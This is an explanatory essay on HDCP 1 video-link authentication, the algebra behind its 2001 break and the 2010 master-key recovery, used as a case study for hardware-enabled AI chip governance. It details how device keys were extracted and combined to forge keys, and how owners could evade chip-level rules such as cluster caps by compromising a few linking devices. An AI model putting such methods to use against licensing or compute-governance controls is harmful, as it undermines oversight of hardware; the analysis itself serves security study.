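# HDCP's authenticated video links, its broken master key, and what they imply for AI chip governance

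## How devices authenticate each other when their owner may be the adversary

Manufacturers can build two electronic components to work together only after each proves to the other that an outside body has approved it. A licensor, which issues a system's keys and sets the terms for using them, may want a film player to send its picture only to licensed displays. A regulator may want the chips in an AI data centre to run at full speed only alongside parts it has cleared. In both cases, a third party owns the two components, may want a different outcome, and can open them.

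High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), Intel's system for digital video links, encrypts the picture between player and display and lets each device check that the other is licensed, as Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains. It is a useful historical test because its licensor, the Intel subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC, relied on keys stored in equipment that customers had bought and taken home, and because the outcome is public.

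### The owner as attacker

Ordinary security protects owners from other people. Schneier's *Separating Data Ownership and Device Ownership* contrasts two safes. The first holds a person's valuables in the basement of a house that person controls, probably with an alarm. The second is in the house of someone the owner of the valuables distrusts. That person does not know the combination but can move the safe, use any tool on it and take as long as he wants, so the safe itself is the only protection. Schneier compares the second safe to copy-protected media, postage meters and cards that store money.

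Engineers learned about this problem early from smart cards. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) treats a card's holder, its issuer and the owner of the data on it as separate parties, any of whom might cheat another. For instance, a building pass may contain a secret value that would let its bearer make more passes. The bearer can take passes to a laboratory, experiment on them freely and destroy some to learn how they work. By 1999, such attacks had already done particular damage to pay-television cards.

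Schneier prefers not to store the secret on a device the attacker holds. A debit card doesn't need to hide a balance, because the bank keeps the balance in its database. This works as long as the payment terminal can contact the bank at every payment, but two components that must authenticate each other without outside help can use only the information stored in them.

The same reversal happens when a regulator wants to police the use of AI chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that chip security has mostly protected the user's secrets, whereas enforcing a rule on a chip makes the user a possible attacker. They borrow a scale with three levels of hostility: attackers at the lowest level spend little and are very averse to discovery, those in the middle will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid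 being caught, and those at the top spend heavily and do not care who finds out. They also note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and small microcontrollers, and may not carry over easily to processors that draw hundreds of watts and need constant cooling. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds a substantial though narrowing gap between the identity checks that vendors now sell for shared clouds and checks that would withstand a state that possesses the chip.

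### Keys, signatures and certificates

The simplest way for two devices to recognise each other is with a shared secret, a value that only they hold. The weakness is that either device can impersonate the other, and anyone who steals the secret from one can impersonate both.

A public and private key pair avoids this. The device keeps the private key to itself and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a random number, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. If the device sends back the correct number, the sender has good reason to think that the device has the private key.

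Signatures use the same key pair in the other direction. The device produces a signature with its private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Because the device computes the signature from the message, a signature copied onto a different message fails the check.

A display still needs a way to check whose public key it has received. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device, much as a driving licence ties a name to a face. Checking the certificate requires the signer's public key, which may need a certificate of its own, and so on up the chain to a root key that the checking device already stores. For computer hardware, this is usually the vendor root key, the manufacturer's top-level signing key. The public half can be stored in millions of products, but the vendor must keep the private half secret because anyone who holds it can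 issue certificates.

Revocation means telling devices to stop accepting a key that is known to be compromised, usually by giving them a list of revoked keys. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that devices check the list only at intervals, so a bad certificate keeps working until the next check, while checking at every use would be very inefficient. A hostile owner adds another problem, because he may withhold the list if it reaches the device through him.

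In attestation, a device signs a report of its identity and its firmware, the built-in software that starts and operates it. An officially sealed taxi meter does something similar when it prints a receipt with the cab's number and the current fare rate. The passenger can trust the receipt without trusting the driver, as long as the driver has not tampered with the meter.

A handshake combines these pieces. To check component B, component A sends it a random number, called a nonce. B signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature along with its certificate. A verifies the certificate up to the root key, uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and checks whether B is on the revocation list. A chooses a new nonce each time, so replaying a recording of an earlier handshake doesn't work. The two then swap roles, and they normally also agree on a new secret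 key to encrypt what follows. Today's servers use standards similar to this, but HDCP 1 has each device add up secret numbers instead of using certificates.

### Accelerators, controllers and binding

An accelerator is a chip or module, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), that does most AI computation. Its server also contains a management controller, a separate and much smaller processor that monitors and manages the machine's parts. This is usually a baseboard management controller (BMC), which typically lets an operator read temperatures, turn the power on or off and install firmware remotely.

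Binding makes an accelerator withhold some or all of its function unless an approved controller or peer (the component at the other end of the link) is present. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related mechanism, component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in combinations that the manufacturer did not intend. They offer it as a way to counter the rebuilding of consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI work, which assembly lines were reported to be doing in November 2023. They also describe a version in which every accelerator has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of its neighbours before exchanging data, and accepts only a limited number of them. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, could authorise a change to that number. Ansari classes such limits, when built into the chip, as speculative.

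The owner can attack binding in two ways. He can try to supply a convincing proof from an unapproved peer, which requires a key. Or he can tamper with the accelerator that checks the proof, so that it keeps running even if the check fails. This requires no key, and improving the handshake's cryptography would not prevent it.

Someone also has to decide what "approved" means. A vendor's certificate shows that the vendor made a part, not that anyone has permission to use it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference description of attestation, gives the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. That requires a narrower list, and who would keep it for AI chips is an open question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees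 for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to enclose each chip with a tamper-proof guard processor, allows for rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

### Four claims that a handshake seems to make

When two components complete a handshake, it is tempting to conclude that all is well at the other end. That conclusion runs together four separate claims:

1. The peer holds a valid key.
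2. The peer is the device to which the key was issued.
3. The peer runs approved firmware.
4. The peer does what the rule requires.

A handshake directly proves only that the peer holds a valid key. Anything else inferred from it depends on further assumptions, which a hostile owner is unusually well placed to make false.

A valid signature shows that the right device is responding only if the private key has never left that device's hardware. O'Gara and colleagues consider a scheme for locating chips in which servers at known places send a challenge and time the chip's signed reply. If the owner can extract the private key and load it into a second chip, the second can stay behind and answer with valid signatures while the first is moved to a forbidden location. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues require that in many cases even a device's owner be unable to extract the key. They also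 note that a chip that generates its own private key need never reveal it, whereas a factory that generates the key elsewhere and copies it onto the chip has to protect both the original and the transfer.

An owner may not need to copy the key. Haldar and colleagues warn that an attacker can let one program pass the check and then have another take over the connection, unless the check gives both ends a shared secret that protects everything sent afterwards. The hardware equivalent would be a genuine component that answers challenges on behalf of an impostor.

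Firmware needs attestation on top of the basic handshake. Haldar and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a small trusted module starts first and computes a hash of the next piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. That piece measures the one after it, and so on up to the program in question. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for whoever receives the resulting report: the signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the fingerprint must match one on a trusted list, and the nonce must be fresh. A false report can pass all three if the owner has compromised the part that does the measuring. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out that signing a measurement does not make it true. A fingerprint taken when a program loads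 also does not reveal what happens to that program afterward.

Even a true report on the right device does not show that the rule is being followed. Ordinary attestation identifies a program but gives no assurance about how it behaves, which Haldar and colleagues regard as its most serious shortcoming. Approved firmware with a bug passes every check because the trusted list contains the buggy version's fingerprint. The rule can also fail without a bug, since a camera on a tripod can record a film from a licensed television that is working correctly. Among AI chips, every handshake on restricted links would still succeed if the owner sent data by another route. O'Gara and colleagues observe that an owner who faces limits on the fast links between accelerators could use the server's main processor instead, at some loss of speed.

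### Class-wide breaks and per-device breaks

Since no hardware keeps out every attacker forever, it matters a great deal how many devices one successful attack can compromise. Schneier's *Class Breaks* illustrates this with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the attacker must start again on the next lock, even if it has the same design. With the electronic locks in hotels, an attacker may find a design flaw that lets him make a card for every door, and once he publishes the method, people with no skill can do the same. From here on, a per-device break means a compromise that the attacker must repeat on each device, as with the mechanical lock. A class-wide break means one that, once achieved, works on every device of a kind, as with the hotel card.

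A little arithmetic shows why the difference outweighs most others. Let D be the cost of working out an attack, c the cost of applying it to one more device, and N the number of devices the attacker needs. The total is

D + c × N.

Suppose, for illustration, that D is $2 million, c is $2,000 and the attacker wants 10,000 accelerators. A per-device break costs him $22 million, plus the labour of opening 10,000 modules without ruining them or attracting attention. If the break is class-wide, c is close to zero and he pays about $2 million. The next attacker, who downloads the result, pays almost nothing. This is why Schneier holds that such a system must withstand the most skilled and best-funded attacker rather than the average one.

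A whole class of devices can be broken in two main ways. The devices may share a flaw, which the vendor may be able to fix with new firmware, though a hostile owner has a strong reason to refuse the update. Or they may depend on a common secret. An attacker who obtains a vendor's private root key can issue certificates for devices that never existed, and revoking them one at a time doesn't stop the attacker, who can always issue more.

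A per-device break on a popular model can end up nearly as damaging as a class-wide one. According to Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), a study of copy protection for film discs, revoking players one by one works only if compromising a single player is rare or costly. That is hard to guarantee once someone has a working technique against a particular model, because practice lowers c in the formula above. Variety in design limits the damage from a class-wide break by making each class smaller. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building key portions of AI chips from reconfigurable circuitry, so that a successful attack on one design would affect only a fraction of the chips in use.

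N deserves the same scrutiny as c. Under a rule that caps the size of AI clusters, an owner might run two permitted clusters and compromise only the few devices that link them. Those devices would pass averaged gradients, the numerical corrections by which a model learns, between the clusters so that they could train one model together. O'Gara and colleagues note that this could make evasion far cheaper than under a rule that forces the attacker to tamper with every chip. Even a design that forces an attacker to break each device separately may therefore give weak protection if compromising a few devices is enough to evade the rule.

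## HDCP 1: the key scheme and the 2001 proof that about forty device keys break it

An attacker who extracted the keys of about forty suitable HDCP 1 players or displays could compute working keys for any number of new devices. Five researchers proved this in 2001, before television makers had widely adopted the system. The proof needs little more than school algebra and starts from the way two HDCP 1 devices agree on a secret.

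### The handshake

The licensor issues two things for every HDCP 1 device. The key selection vector (KSV) is a public identifier of 40 bits, exactly 20 of them ones. The device key is a secret list of forty 56-bit numbers. Revision 1.0 of the specification, Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), sets out how a source (such as a player) and a sink (such as a display) use them:

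1. The source sends the sink its KSV and a 64-bit pseudo-random number.
2. The sink returns its own KSV, plus one bit that indicates whether it is a repeater, a device that passes the video on to others.
3. The source checks that the sink's KSV has 20 ones and 20 zeros and is not on the revocation list.
4. Each device takes the numbers in its own device key that stand at the positions where the other's KSV has a one, and adds these twenty numbers together. It keeps only the last 56 bits of the total (addition modulo 2^56). If the licensor issued both keys, the two totals are equal.
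5. Each device feeds its total and the random number into HDCP's cipher, which produces a session key for encrypting the video and a 16-bit response.
6. The source reads the sink's response, which must be ready within 100 milliseconds, and compares it with its own. If the two match, it starts to send encrypted video.

A sink that guessed the response would be right once in 65,536 tries, so the source repeats a similar comparison about every two seconds while the video plays. In the specification's worked example with sample keys, the source and the sink add up different sets of twenty numbers and both get the hexadecimal total 5309c7d22fcecc.

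A repeater reports the KSVs of everything connected behind it, up to 128 devices in seven levels, and the source checks each KSV against the revocation list. The list comes with the films, and the licensor signs it with a standard public-key algorithm. HDCP's designers used public-key cryptography for this list, which only sources have to verify, but not for the handshake, which every display has to perform.

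The check also runs in only one direction. The source verifies the sink, but the sink accepts video from any source and contributes no random number of its own. Irwin (2001) noticed in *Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP* that an owner could therefore record everything a player sends and later replay it to the same display. The studios presumably cared more about unlicensed displays and recorders than about unlicensed players.

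### Blom's scheme and the 10,000-gate budget

The two totals agree because of a technique that Rolf Blom, an engineer at Ericsson, developed in the early 1980s. Blom (1985), in *An Optimal Class of Symmetric Key Generation Systems*, considered a network in which every pair of users needs its own secret key. With n users, each would have to store n − 1 keys, which is impractical in a large network. In Blom's scheme, a central authority draws up a secret k-by-k table of random numbers and gives each user only k numbers computed from it. Any two users can then each compute the same key by combining their own secret numbers with public information about the other.

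Blom chose k to set the level of security. Fewer than k users who pool their secrets learn nothing about anyone else's keys, but k or more learn every key in the network. He showed that no scheme with this guarantee can use less storage.

HDCP 1 uses a scheme very similar to Blom's, with k equal to 40. A device key takes up only 280 bytes, however many devices the licensor approves. But Blom's guarantee is useful only if k is larger than the number of users who might conspire, and 40 is small for a product sold to the public by the million.

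Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues report in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that HDCP's designers told them the system had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the elementary circuits from which engineers build a chip. The five researchers concluded that this limit had led the designers to invent their own algorithms instead of using published public-key methods. They also thanked Intel and the licensor for pointing them to Blom's work. So by late 2001 people at Intel or the licensor knew of Blom's paper, which states the threshold, but this does not settle whether the designers knew of it when they chose forty.

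### A toy version with four numbers

As a small example, suppose the master key is a table of four rows and four columns, all arithmetic is modulo 256 (totals wrap around to 0 on reaching 256), and each KSV has four bits, two of them ones. There are then six possible KSVs. The real system has a 40 by 40 table and about 138 billion possible KSVs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
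| Row 1 | 12 | 200 | 37 | 90 |
| Row 2 | 155 | 8 | 61 | 244 |
| Row 3 | 73 | 129 | 250 | 16 |
| Row 4 | 31 | 102 | 5 | 187 |

A source's key is the sum of the rows its KSV selects, and a sink's key is the sum of the columns its KSV selects. Real HDCP uses the same rule, according to 38C3's *The master key* (2024), the abstract of a talk by the people who published HDCP's actual table in 2010.

If a source has the KSV 1100, the licensor adds rows 1 and 2 and gives it the key (167, 208, 98, 78). If a sink has the KSV 0101, the licensor adds columns 2 and 4 and gives it the key (34, 252, 145, 33).

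When the two devices connect, the source receives 0101 and adds the second and fourth numbers of its own key: 208 + 78 = 286, which is 30 modulo 256. The sink receives 1100 and adds the first and second numbers of its own key: 34 + 252 = 286, which is also 30. The results match because both are the sum of the same four cells of the table, where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 2 and 4. In the real system, the sum covers 400 cells.

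Now suppose an attacker has opened three sources and read out their keys. He has never seen the table. He notices that

1100 − 0110 + 0011 = 1001

if he treats each position separately. The result has two ones, so it is a well-formed KSV. He does the same sum with the three keys:

| KSV | Source key |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 167, 208, 98, 78 |
| 0110 | 228, 137, 55, 4 |
| 0011 | 104, 231, 255, 203 |
| 1100 − 0110 + 0011 = 1001 | 43, 46, 42, 21 |

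The last line is the key the licensor would have computed for 1001 by adding rows 1 and 4. The attacker can test it on the sink whose KSV is 0101. The forged source adds the second and fourth numbers of its key, 46 + 21 = 67, and the sink adds the first and fourth numbers of its own, 34 + 33 = 67. The sums match, so the handshake succeeds even though the licensor never approved the source.

If he opens one more source, with the KSV 1010, and takes a fourth key, he can also make the sixth and last key, because 1100 + 0011 − 1010 = 0101.

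Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used a similar example in *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (Princeton CITP, 2006). Four conspirators each imagine a handshake with a fifth device and write an equation for the total it would have to produce. Together they solve the four equations for the device's four secret numbers. In the version Felten first posted, one equation followed from the other three, so there was no single solution. A reader spotted this, and Felten changed one device's numbers. A real attacker has to watch for the same problem when choosing the forty devices.

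### Why a cleverer table would not have helped

In 2001, Crosby and colleagues proved that real device keys must combine as neatly as those in the toy example. A proof was needed because the specification does not disclose how the licensor computes device keys, and the licensor could conceivably have used a more complicated method whose keys did not combine this way.

Write v for a device's KSV, u for its device key, and u · v for the total that results from adding the numbers in u that v selects. The handshake works only if, for any two licensed devices A and B,

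u(A) · v(B) = u(B) · v(A).

Suppose that a device C has a KSV equal to v(1) − v(2) + v(3), where 1, 2 and 3 are devices whose keys the attacker has. Let X be any device that C might connect to. Then

u(C) · v(X) = u(X) · v(C)
= u(X) · v(1) − u(X) · v(2) + u(X) · v(3)
= u(1) · v(X) − u(2) · v(X) + u(3) · v(X)
= [u(1) − u(2) + u(3)] · v(X).

The first line holds because C and X have to agree. The second writes out C's KSV. The third holds because devices 1, 2 and 3 also have to agree with X. The last line is the total the attacker gets from his combination of three keys, and it equals the total from C's official key for any X. The two keys might be different lists of numbers, but no handshake could reveal the difference.

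The same argument covers any other combination. Whatever procedure the licensor followed in private, the keys it produced had to behave as if they came from a 40-by-40 table, or some licensed players would not have worked with some licensed displays. The weakness is in the published handshake, so the licensor could not have removed it by choosing better secret numbers.

### Forty keys and where to get them

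Given forty suitable pairs of a KSV and its device key, an attacker can recover the table by solving a set of linear equations. The standard method is Gaussian elimination, which eliminates the unknowns one at a time. The researchers adapted it because dividing by an even number is not always possible modulo 2^56. The calculation takes seconds on a desktop computer. The recovered table may differ from the licensor's, but it produces a working key for every valid KSV.

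The forty pairs are suitable if combinations of their KSVs reach every other KSV. Blom had avoided this complication by choosing public values any k of which would do. With HDCP's KSVs it is partly a matter of luck, so Crosby and colleagues generated 10,000 random collections of each size and counted how many contained a suitable forty:

| KSVs collected | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
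| Chance that they suffice | .295 | .773 | .940 | .982 | .997 | .999 |

An attacker would not need to open the surplus devices. Every HDCP device gives its KSV to anything that requests it, so he could collect KSVs and find forty that work together before extracting any keys. Irwin sampled 1,000 cases and estimated that an attacker would need about 73 devices on average. That is hard to reconcile with the larger simulation, in which fifty were almost certain to be enough. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who found the flaw independently, also used a figure of fifty.

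An attacker could get the keys by taking apart forty devices, or forty of the computer programs that played protected video, or by buying them. The licence agreement let a manufacturer buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each. Each such purchase contained 250 times as many keys as the attack needs, so one dishonest employee with access to them could have broken the whole system.

Irwin described a slower attack that doesn't require opening a device. An eavesdropper on the cable sees everything he needs to decrypt the video except the 56-bit total. He can record a few seconds and have computers try all 2^56 possible totals, about 72 quadrillion, a search that others had already shown to be feasible for keys of that length. Each total he finds gives him one equation about a display's forty secret numbers. Forty searches against suitable peers give him nearly the whole device key, so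 forty displays take 1,600 searches. Irwin's version of the algebra loses some leading bits, which leaves an average of 256 candidates for the total on any new connection, few enough for a device to try them all in seconds.

In the cost formula D + c × N, an attacker on HDCP 1 incurs the per-device cost c about forty times. By then he has broken the whole class of devices, so further devices add almost nothing to his total cost.

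### Why revocation and signatures fail

Because every device has its own KSV, the licensor can revoke one compromised display without affecting any others. This is a reasonable defence against someone who steals a single key, because copies of that key work only until the licensor discovers them and revokes the KSV.

An attacker with forty device keys can pick a KSV that is not on the revocation list, compute the key for it, and pick another when the licensor revokes that one. Revoking the original forty devices does not stop the attack, because the attacker uses their keys only to compute new ones and never has to present them to a player. Irwin called the revocation list "virtually useless" for this reason.

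Crosby first described the flaw in *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (2001), where he considered whether the licensor could respond by revoking every KSV that an attacker can reach from stolen keys. He estimated that each additional independent theft roughly doubles the number of keys an attacker can forge, so after forty suitable thefts the revocation list would include every HDCP display in the world. He also suggested that the licensor issue no more than 39 different KSVs. This would keep attackers below the threshold, but many customers would share each KSV, and revoking one pirate's device would disable all of theirs. His remaining suggestions were to replace the addition with something nonlinear, or to accept that a person who can examine the hardware will win.

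The licensor might instead have issued KSVs from a restricted family, to make it harder to find an unused KSV with exactly twenty 1 bits. Crosby and colleagues thought an attacker could still find one by brute force. The attacker might also avoid the search by building a display that repeats the player's own KSV back to it. The handshake does not require a device to check that its peer's KSV differs from its own, and a revocation list cannot block a display that presents a different KSV to each player. This trick, which Crosby and colleagues called parroting, works only if the licensor generates source keys and sink keys by the same rule.

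A more natural repair is for the licensor to sign every KSV, so that devices can reject any it did not issue. Crosby and colleagues concluded that this would stop only newly forged keys. An attacker with the master key can compute the device key for any KSV he sees, and both the KSV and its signature cross the cable unencrypted. He can watch a player connect to a display, work out their shared total and decrypt the film. He can also copy a genuine display's KSV and signature into his own device and add the device key he has computed. The licensor could not revoke the copy without also revoking the genuine display.

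An ordinary certificate works better than a signed KSV would, because nobody can feasibly compute a private key from the signed public key, whereas anyone with the master key can calculate a device's secret from its KSV. Longer device keys would not fix this. Crosby and colleagues pointed out in their workshop talk that if each key had n numbers instead of forty, an attacker would need n sets of keys and could then decrypt video and clone devices as before.

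### The replacement they proposed

Crosby and colleagues recommended that the industry replace HDCP's handshake with conventional cryptography. To estimate how many gates this would take, they looked for compact existing circuits. They found one for the public-key algorithm RSA that used 18,000 gates and one for the cipher KASUMI that used 3,000. They allowed 9,000 more for the rest of HDCP's logic, which they considered generous, for a total of about 30,000.

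The estimate was rough. They had not checked whether KASUMI could keep up with uncompressed video, and if it couldn't, the estimate could have been too low. But the RSA circuit supported much longer keys than they thought necessary, so they expected a smaller one to be enough. They acknowledged that nobody had yet shown how to build a secure system in 10,000 gates.

Felten suggested another standard method, offline Diffie–Hellman, in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*. Two devices using it also exchange public values and combine them with private ones to reach the same secret. The combination is nonlinear, so an attacker can write down equations but has no practical way to solve them. Anyone can generate a valid pair of values in this system, so the licensor would have to sign each approved device's public value, and devices would have to check the signature. HDCP's structure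 was so similar that Felten suspected the designers had wanted to use this method and had settled for something weaker when it would not fit.

### How the industry and the researchers reacted

Ferguson announced his result at a hacker conference in the Netherlands in August 2001. *Dutch crypto whiz broke dig-vid scheme* (McCullagh, 2001) reports him saying that an experienced computer professional could recover the master key in two weeks with four ordinary PCs and fifty displays. It also quotes an earlier article in which a product specialist at the electronics company JVC maintained that nobody could break HDCP because only high-definition televisions would contain the decoder, although customers would own those televisions and therefore have access to the decoder.

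Ferguson did not release his method. *Declaration of Niels Ferguson* (Ferguson 2001), a statement to an American court, explains that he had planned to submit a paper to a workshop in Philadelphia that November but feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law against circumventing copy protection. American authorities had just arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, over software he had written in Russia, and a US lawyer had told Ferguson that publishing in Amsterdam would not protect him. Intel had not threatened him (Ferguson 2001, *Censorship in action*), but he thought that a film studio might sue or the Justice Department might prosecute. He predicted that someone else would repeat his work and perhaps put the master key on the internet, after the industry had paid to build HDCP into every device.

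Ferguson's silence did not keep the flaw secret. Crosby had posted his note in May, Irwin's paper was online by early August, and the five researchers presented their proof at the workshop Ferguson had meant to write for. Crosby knew of at least four independent discoveries, which is unsurprising for what he called a straightforward use of old mathematics. Ferguson wrote that, given the legal risk, he did not expect to analyse any more such systems while the DMCA remained in its current form.

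The licensor, which had commented on the paper, kept the handshake. When Felten returned to the subject in April 2006, he found no sign that the discovery had changed Hollywood's plans for high-definition television. He thought someone would almost certainly publish the master key within a few years, and someone did in 2010.

### Cost, compatibility and lawsuits

The stronger design needed about 20,000 more gates per device than the weak one. The cost of those gates is unclear. In the last post of his series, Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, Felten estimated that 10,000 gates cost at most around $100, and possibly much less. At the upper figure, a secure handshake would have added $200 to the price of every television. But HDCP itself would have added $100 at that rate, which manufacturers seem unlikely to have accepted. A reader who had worked on chips of more than a million gates replied that a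 whole chip cost less than half of Felten's $100. By that estimate, the extra 20,000 gates come to less than a dollar.

Even a dollar per television can matter to a company that sells millions of them, especially if someone else gets the benefit. Another reader argued that manufacturers pay for the circuitry while film studios get the protection, so manufacturers add just enough security to persuade the studios to release their films. This seems a plausible explanation for the 10,000-gate limit, but it comes from an anonymous comment, and the companies' deliberations are not public.

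Felten had a more cynical explanation. He doubted that the designers were trying to prevent piracy at all, because in 2006 pirates had no affordable way to record the huge amount of data in uncompressed high-definition video, and he expected the master key to be public by the time they did. Under the DMCA, copyright owners could sue anyone who sold a device that got around the encryption, even if the encryption was weak. The 10,000-gate design gave them that right, and another 20,000 gates would have added little to it. EFF's *DMCA encourages bad security* (2006) took up the argument and blamed the law for rewarding cheap protection.

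Felten admitted that he could not prove the designers had known about the flaw. His theory also doesn't explain why HDCP has revocation lists, reports from every repeater and a fresh check every two seconds, which a system that existed only to support lawsuits would hardly need. These features suggest that somebody wanted HDCP to work. A third reader, an engineer who had seen several security projects fail, thought that managers had cut the gate budget by two thirds, believing that security would shrink in proportion. Felten answered that managers who cared about security would have listened to their engineers.

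Compatibility cannot explain the original choice, and it was a weak excuse in 2001, when Ferguson was urging the industry to fix HDCP before deploying it widely. It became a much better one as sales grew, because a new handshake works only if the devices at both ends support it. A new player could show protected films on televisions that people already owned only by also accepting the old handshake, which would leave it open to forged HDCP 1 keys.

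Contracts also tied the parties to the system. Broadcasters' licences obliged them to switch on a suitable protection mechanism, and receivers and displays had to have that mechanism built in, according to Westerkamp's account from the manufacturers' side in *HDMI & HDCP* (2007). By 2010 HDCP had several hundred licensees and a large stock of devices in use, according to an Intel statement in TechSpot's *Intel leaked HDCP master key is real but its no big deal*. AMD's *Formatting HDCP Keys for HDCP 1.x* (2025), part of a manual for current video hardware, still explains how to load a KSV and its list of secret numbers in the old format.

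The licensor, Digital Content Protection LLC, redesigned HDCP before 2010, but the new version did not replace HDCP 1. After revisions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, it issued *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2008), the specification for HDCP 2.0, in which each sink has an RSA key and a certificate. HDCP 2.0 was for any wired or wireless link, such as video sent over a home network, and it provided for converters to and from HDCP 1. According to *Reposted* (2012), a review of the new protocol's cryptography, HDCP 2 had barely reached the shops by August 2012, almost two years after the HDCP 1 master key appeared online.

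## The 2010 master key: how it was recovered and what changed afterwards

The table that Ferguson and Felten had expected to see on the internet appeared in September 2010. BGR dates the anonymous post on Pastebin, a text-sharing website, to the 13th. The post contained forty rows of forty numbers, a heading that urged readers to copy the text elsewhere, and brief instructions for adding up rows or columns to make a key for any source or sink. TechSpot reported that the news spread through a link on Twitter.

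On Tuesday, Intel officials said they had been unable to verify the post, and Stephen Balogh, the licensor's president, confirmed only that his company was investigating, according to Fox News' *Has HDTV Code Been Cracked?*. On Thursday, Intel confirmed that the table was genuine. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, said Intel had derived device keys from the table and that they worked with keys from its own system, according to iClarified's *Intel Confirms Leaked 'Master Key' to Unlock HD is Real* (2010).

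Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* reports that a supporter of copy protection, who had written a book on the subject, insisted that week that HDCP had no master key. He argued that Hollywood would never have agreed to a system with one.

Intel's test showed that the table worked but not where it came from. An employee of the licensor might have copied it, or an outsider might have computed it from about forty device keys. Reports of Intel's view differed. Prince (2010), in *Intel Investigating HDCP Master Key Exposure*, quoted Waldrop saying that the company was still looking into "how someone might have determined it". Mastis (2010), in *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real*, reported that Waldrop had told a Washington television station that Intel believed someone had generated the table with a computer and that nobody inside the company had leaked it. The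 following week, Infosecurity Magazine's *Intel investigates how anti-piracy HDCP protocol was exposed* still treated the question as open.

The answer matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. Stricter control of the licensor's files might have stopped a dishonest employee, but it would not have stopped someone who computed the table from products sold in shops.

### The account from 2024

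On 28 December 2024, two hackers who call themselves segher and Wanda claimed responsibility at the Chaos Communication Congress (38C3), a large annual hacker conference in Germany. They wrote in the abstract of their talk that they had derived the key using public sources and cheap hardware. segher had earlier reverse-engineered most of Nintendo's Wii console.

According to their slides for 38C3, the work began with firmware updates that manufacturers had published for customers. One update contained a KSV together with its device key. They kept finding more until they had "seven or eight or nine". Nobody had to open a device to get these keys.

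They still needed more than thirty. They considered buying many Mac laptops, but could not easily extract the keys from them. Wanda, meanwhile, was studying NVIDIA's graphics chips for nouveau, a project that develops free drivers for them. The chips contained several small processors that NVIDIA calls Falcons. One of these handled copy protection, using a security unit with its own encryption instructions and stored secrets.

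A graphics card is an HDCP source, so each card needs a device key. NVIDIA stored this key, encrypted, in a separate memory chip on the card. If the graphics processor was part of a motherboard's chipset, NVIDIA stored the encrypted key in the motherboard's firmware memory instead. Each time the machine started, the security processor ran an NVIDIA-signed program that decrypted the key and sent it over a dedicated internal connection to the circuits that drive the display.

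The arrangement kept the decrypted key away from the computer's main processor, which the owner controls. However, every card used the same secret to decrypt its key, so anyone who learned that secret could decrypt the HDCP key of any card in the product line. The security unit contained 63 secrets that were identical in all the chips and one shorter number unique to each chip, but the HDCP key's encryption did not depend on the unique number.

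The security unit had rules to stop unapproved programs from reading its secrets. Wanda found flaws that let such programs work out the secrets indirectly, including secrets that even NVIDIA's approved programs could not read. An undocumented step in the decryption program delayed the work but added only obscurity. The flaws affected the first version of Falcon, which NVIDIA had used in only three products, a low-end graphics chip and two motherboard chipsets. NVIDIA had fixed them in the next generation before Wanda looked at any Falcon.

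A colleague known as Bushing then bought about 45 suitable cards from Newegg, an online shop. The group read out the keys, then returned the cards for a refund at that day's price, which left them with a profit. In the cost formula D + c × N, D was research that Wanda had partly done for nouveau anyway, N was about 45, and c was negative.

If every card yielded a key, the group had somewhat more than fifty pairs, including those from the firmware updates. According to a 2001 simulation by Crosby and colleagues, that was almost certain to be enough to recover the master key.

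### A table that works without being the original

The group solved the equations by Gaussian elimination, as the 2001 proof had described, but the keys did not determine every cell of the licensor's table. Every KSV contains exactly twenty ones, so no combination of KSVs isolates a single row or column. Different tables can also give the same handshake totals. Suppose that someone adds 2^52 to every cell. Each total is a sum of 400 cells, so it grows by

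400 × 2^52 = 25 × 2^56,

which is zero modulo 2^56. Every handshake works as before, although all 1,600 numbers have changed.

segher needed only one table that worked, and filled the undetermined parts with random numbers. The purpose was concealment. Without the random numbers, someone might have been able to tell from the table which key pairs the group had used.

This detail may explain why Intel so quickly ruled out a leak. The licensor had the original table. An employee's copy would have matched it exactly, while segher's table would have produced the right totals from different numbers. In Mastis's report, Waldrop gave no reason for Intel's belief, so this explanation is a guess, but Intel could have made the comparison in minutes.

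The group then looked for a way to publish anonymously. They approached WikiLeaks, which declined because the material did not fit its mission, and they posted the table on Pastebin.

They gave their account from memory fourteen years later, and it is vague about some of the numbers. But it matches Intel's early view that somebody had computed the table, and Wanda's description of the security processor is specific enough for a specialist with one of the old cards to test.

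### Three weaknesses and who was responsible for them

The recovery combined a weakness in Intel's key scheme with two in NVIDIA's products, and each would have needed a different repair.

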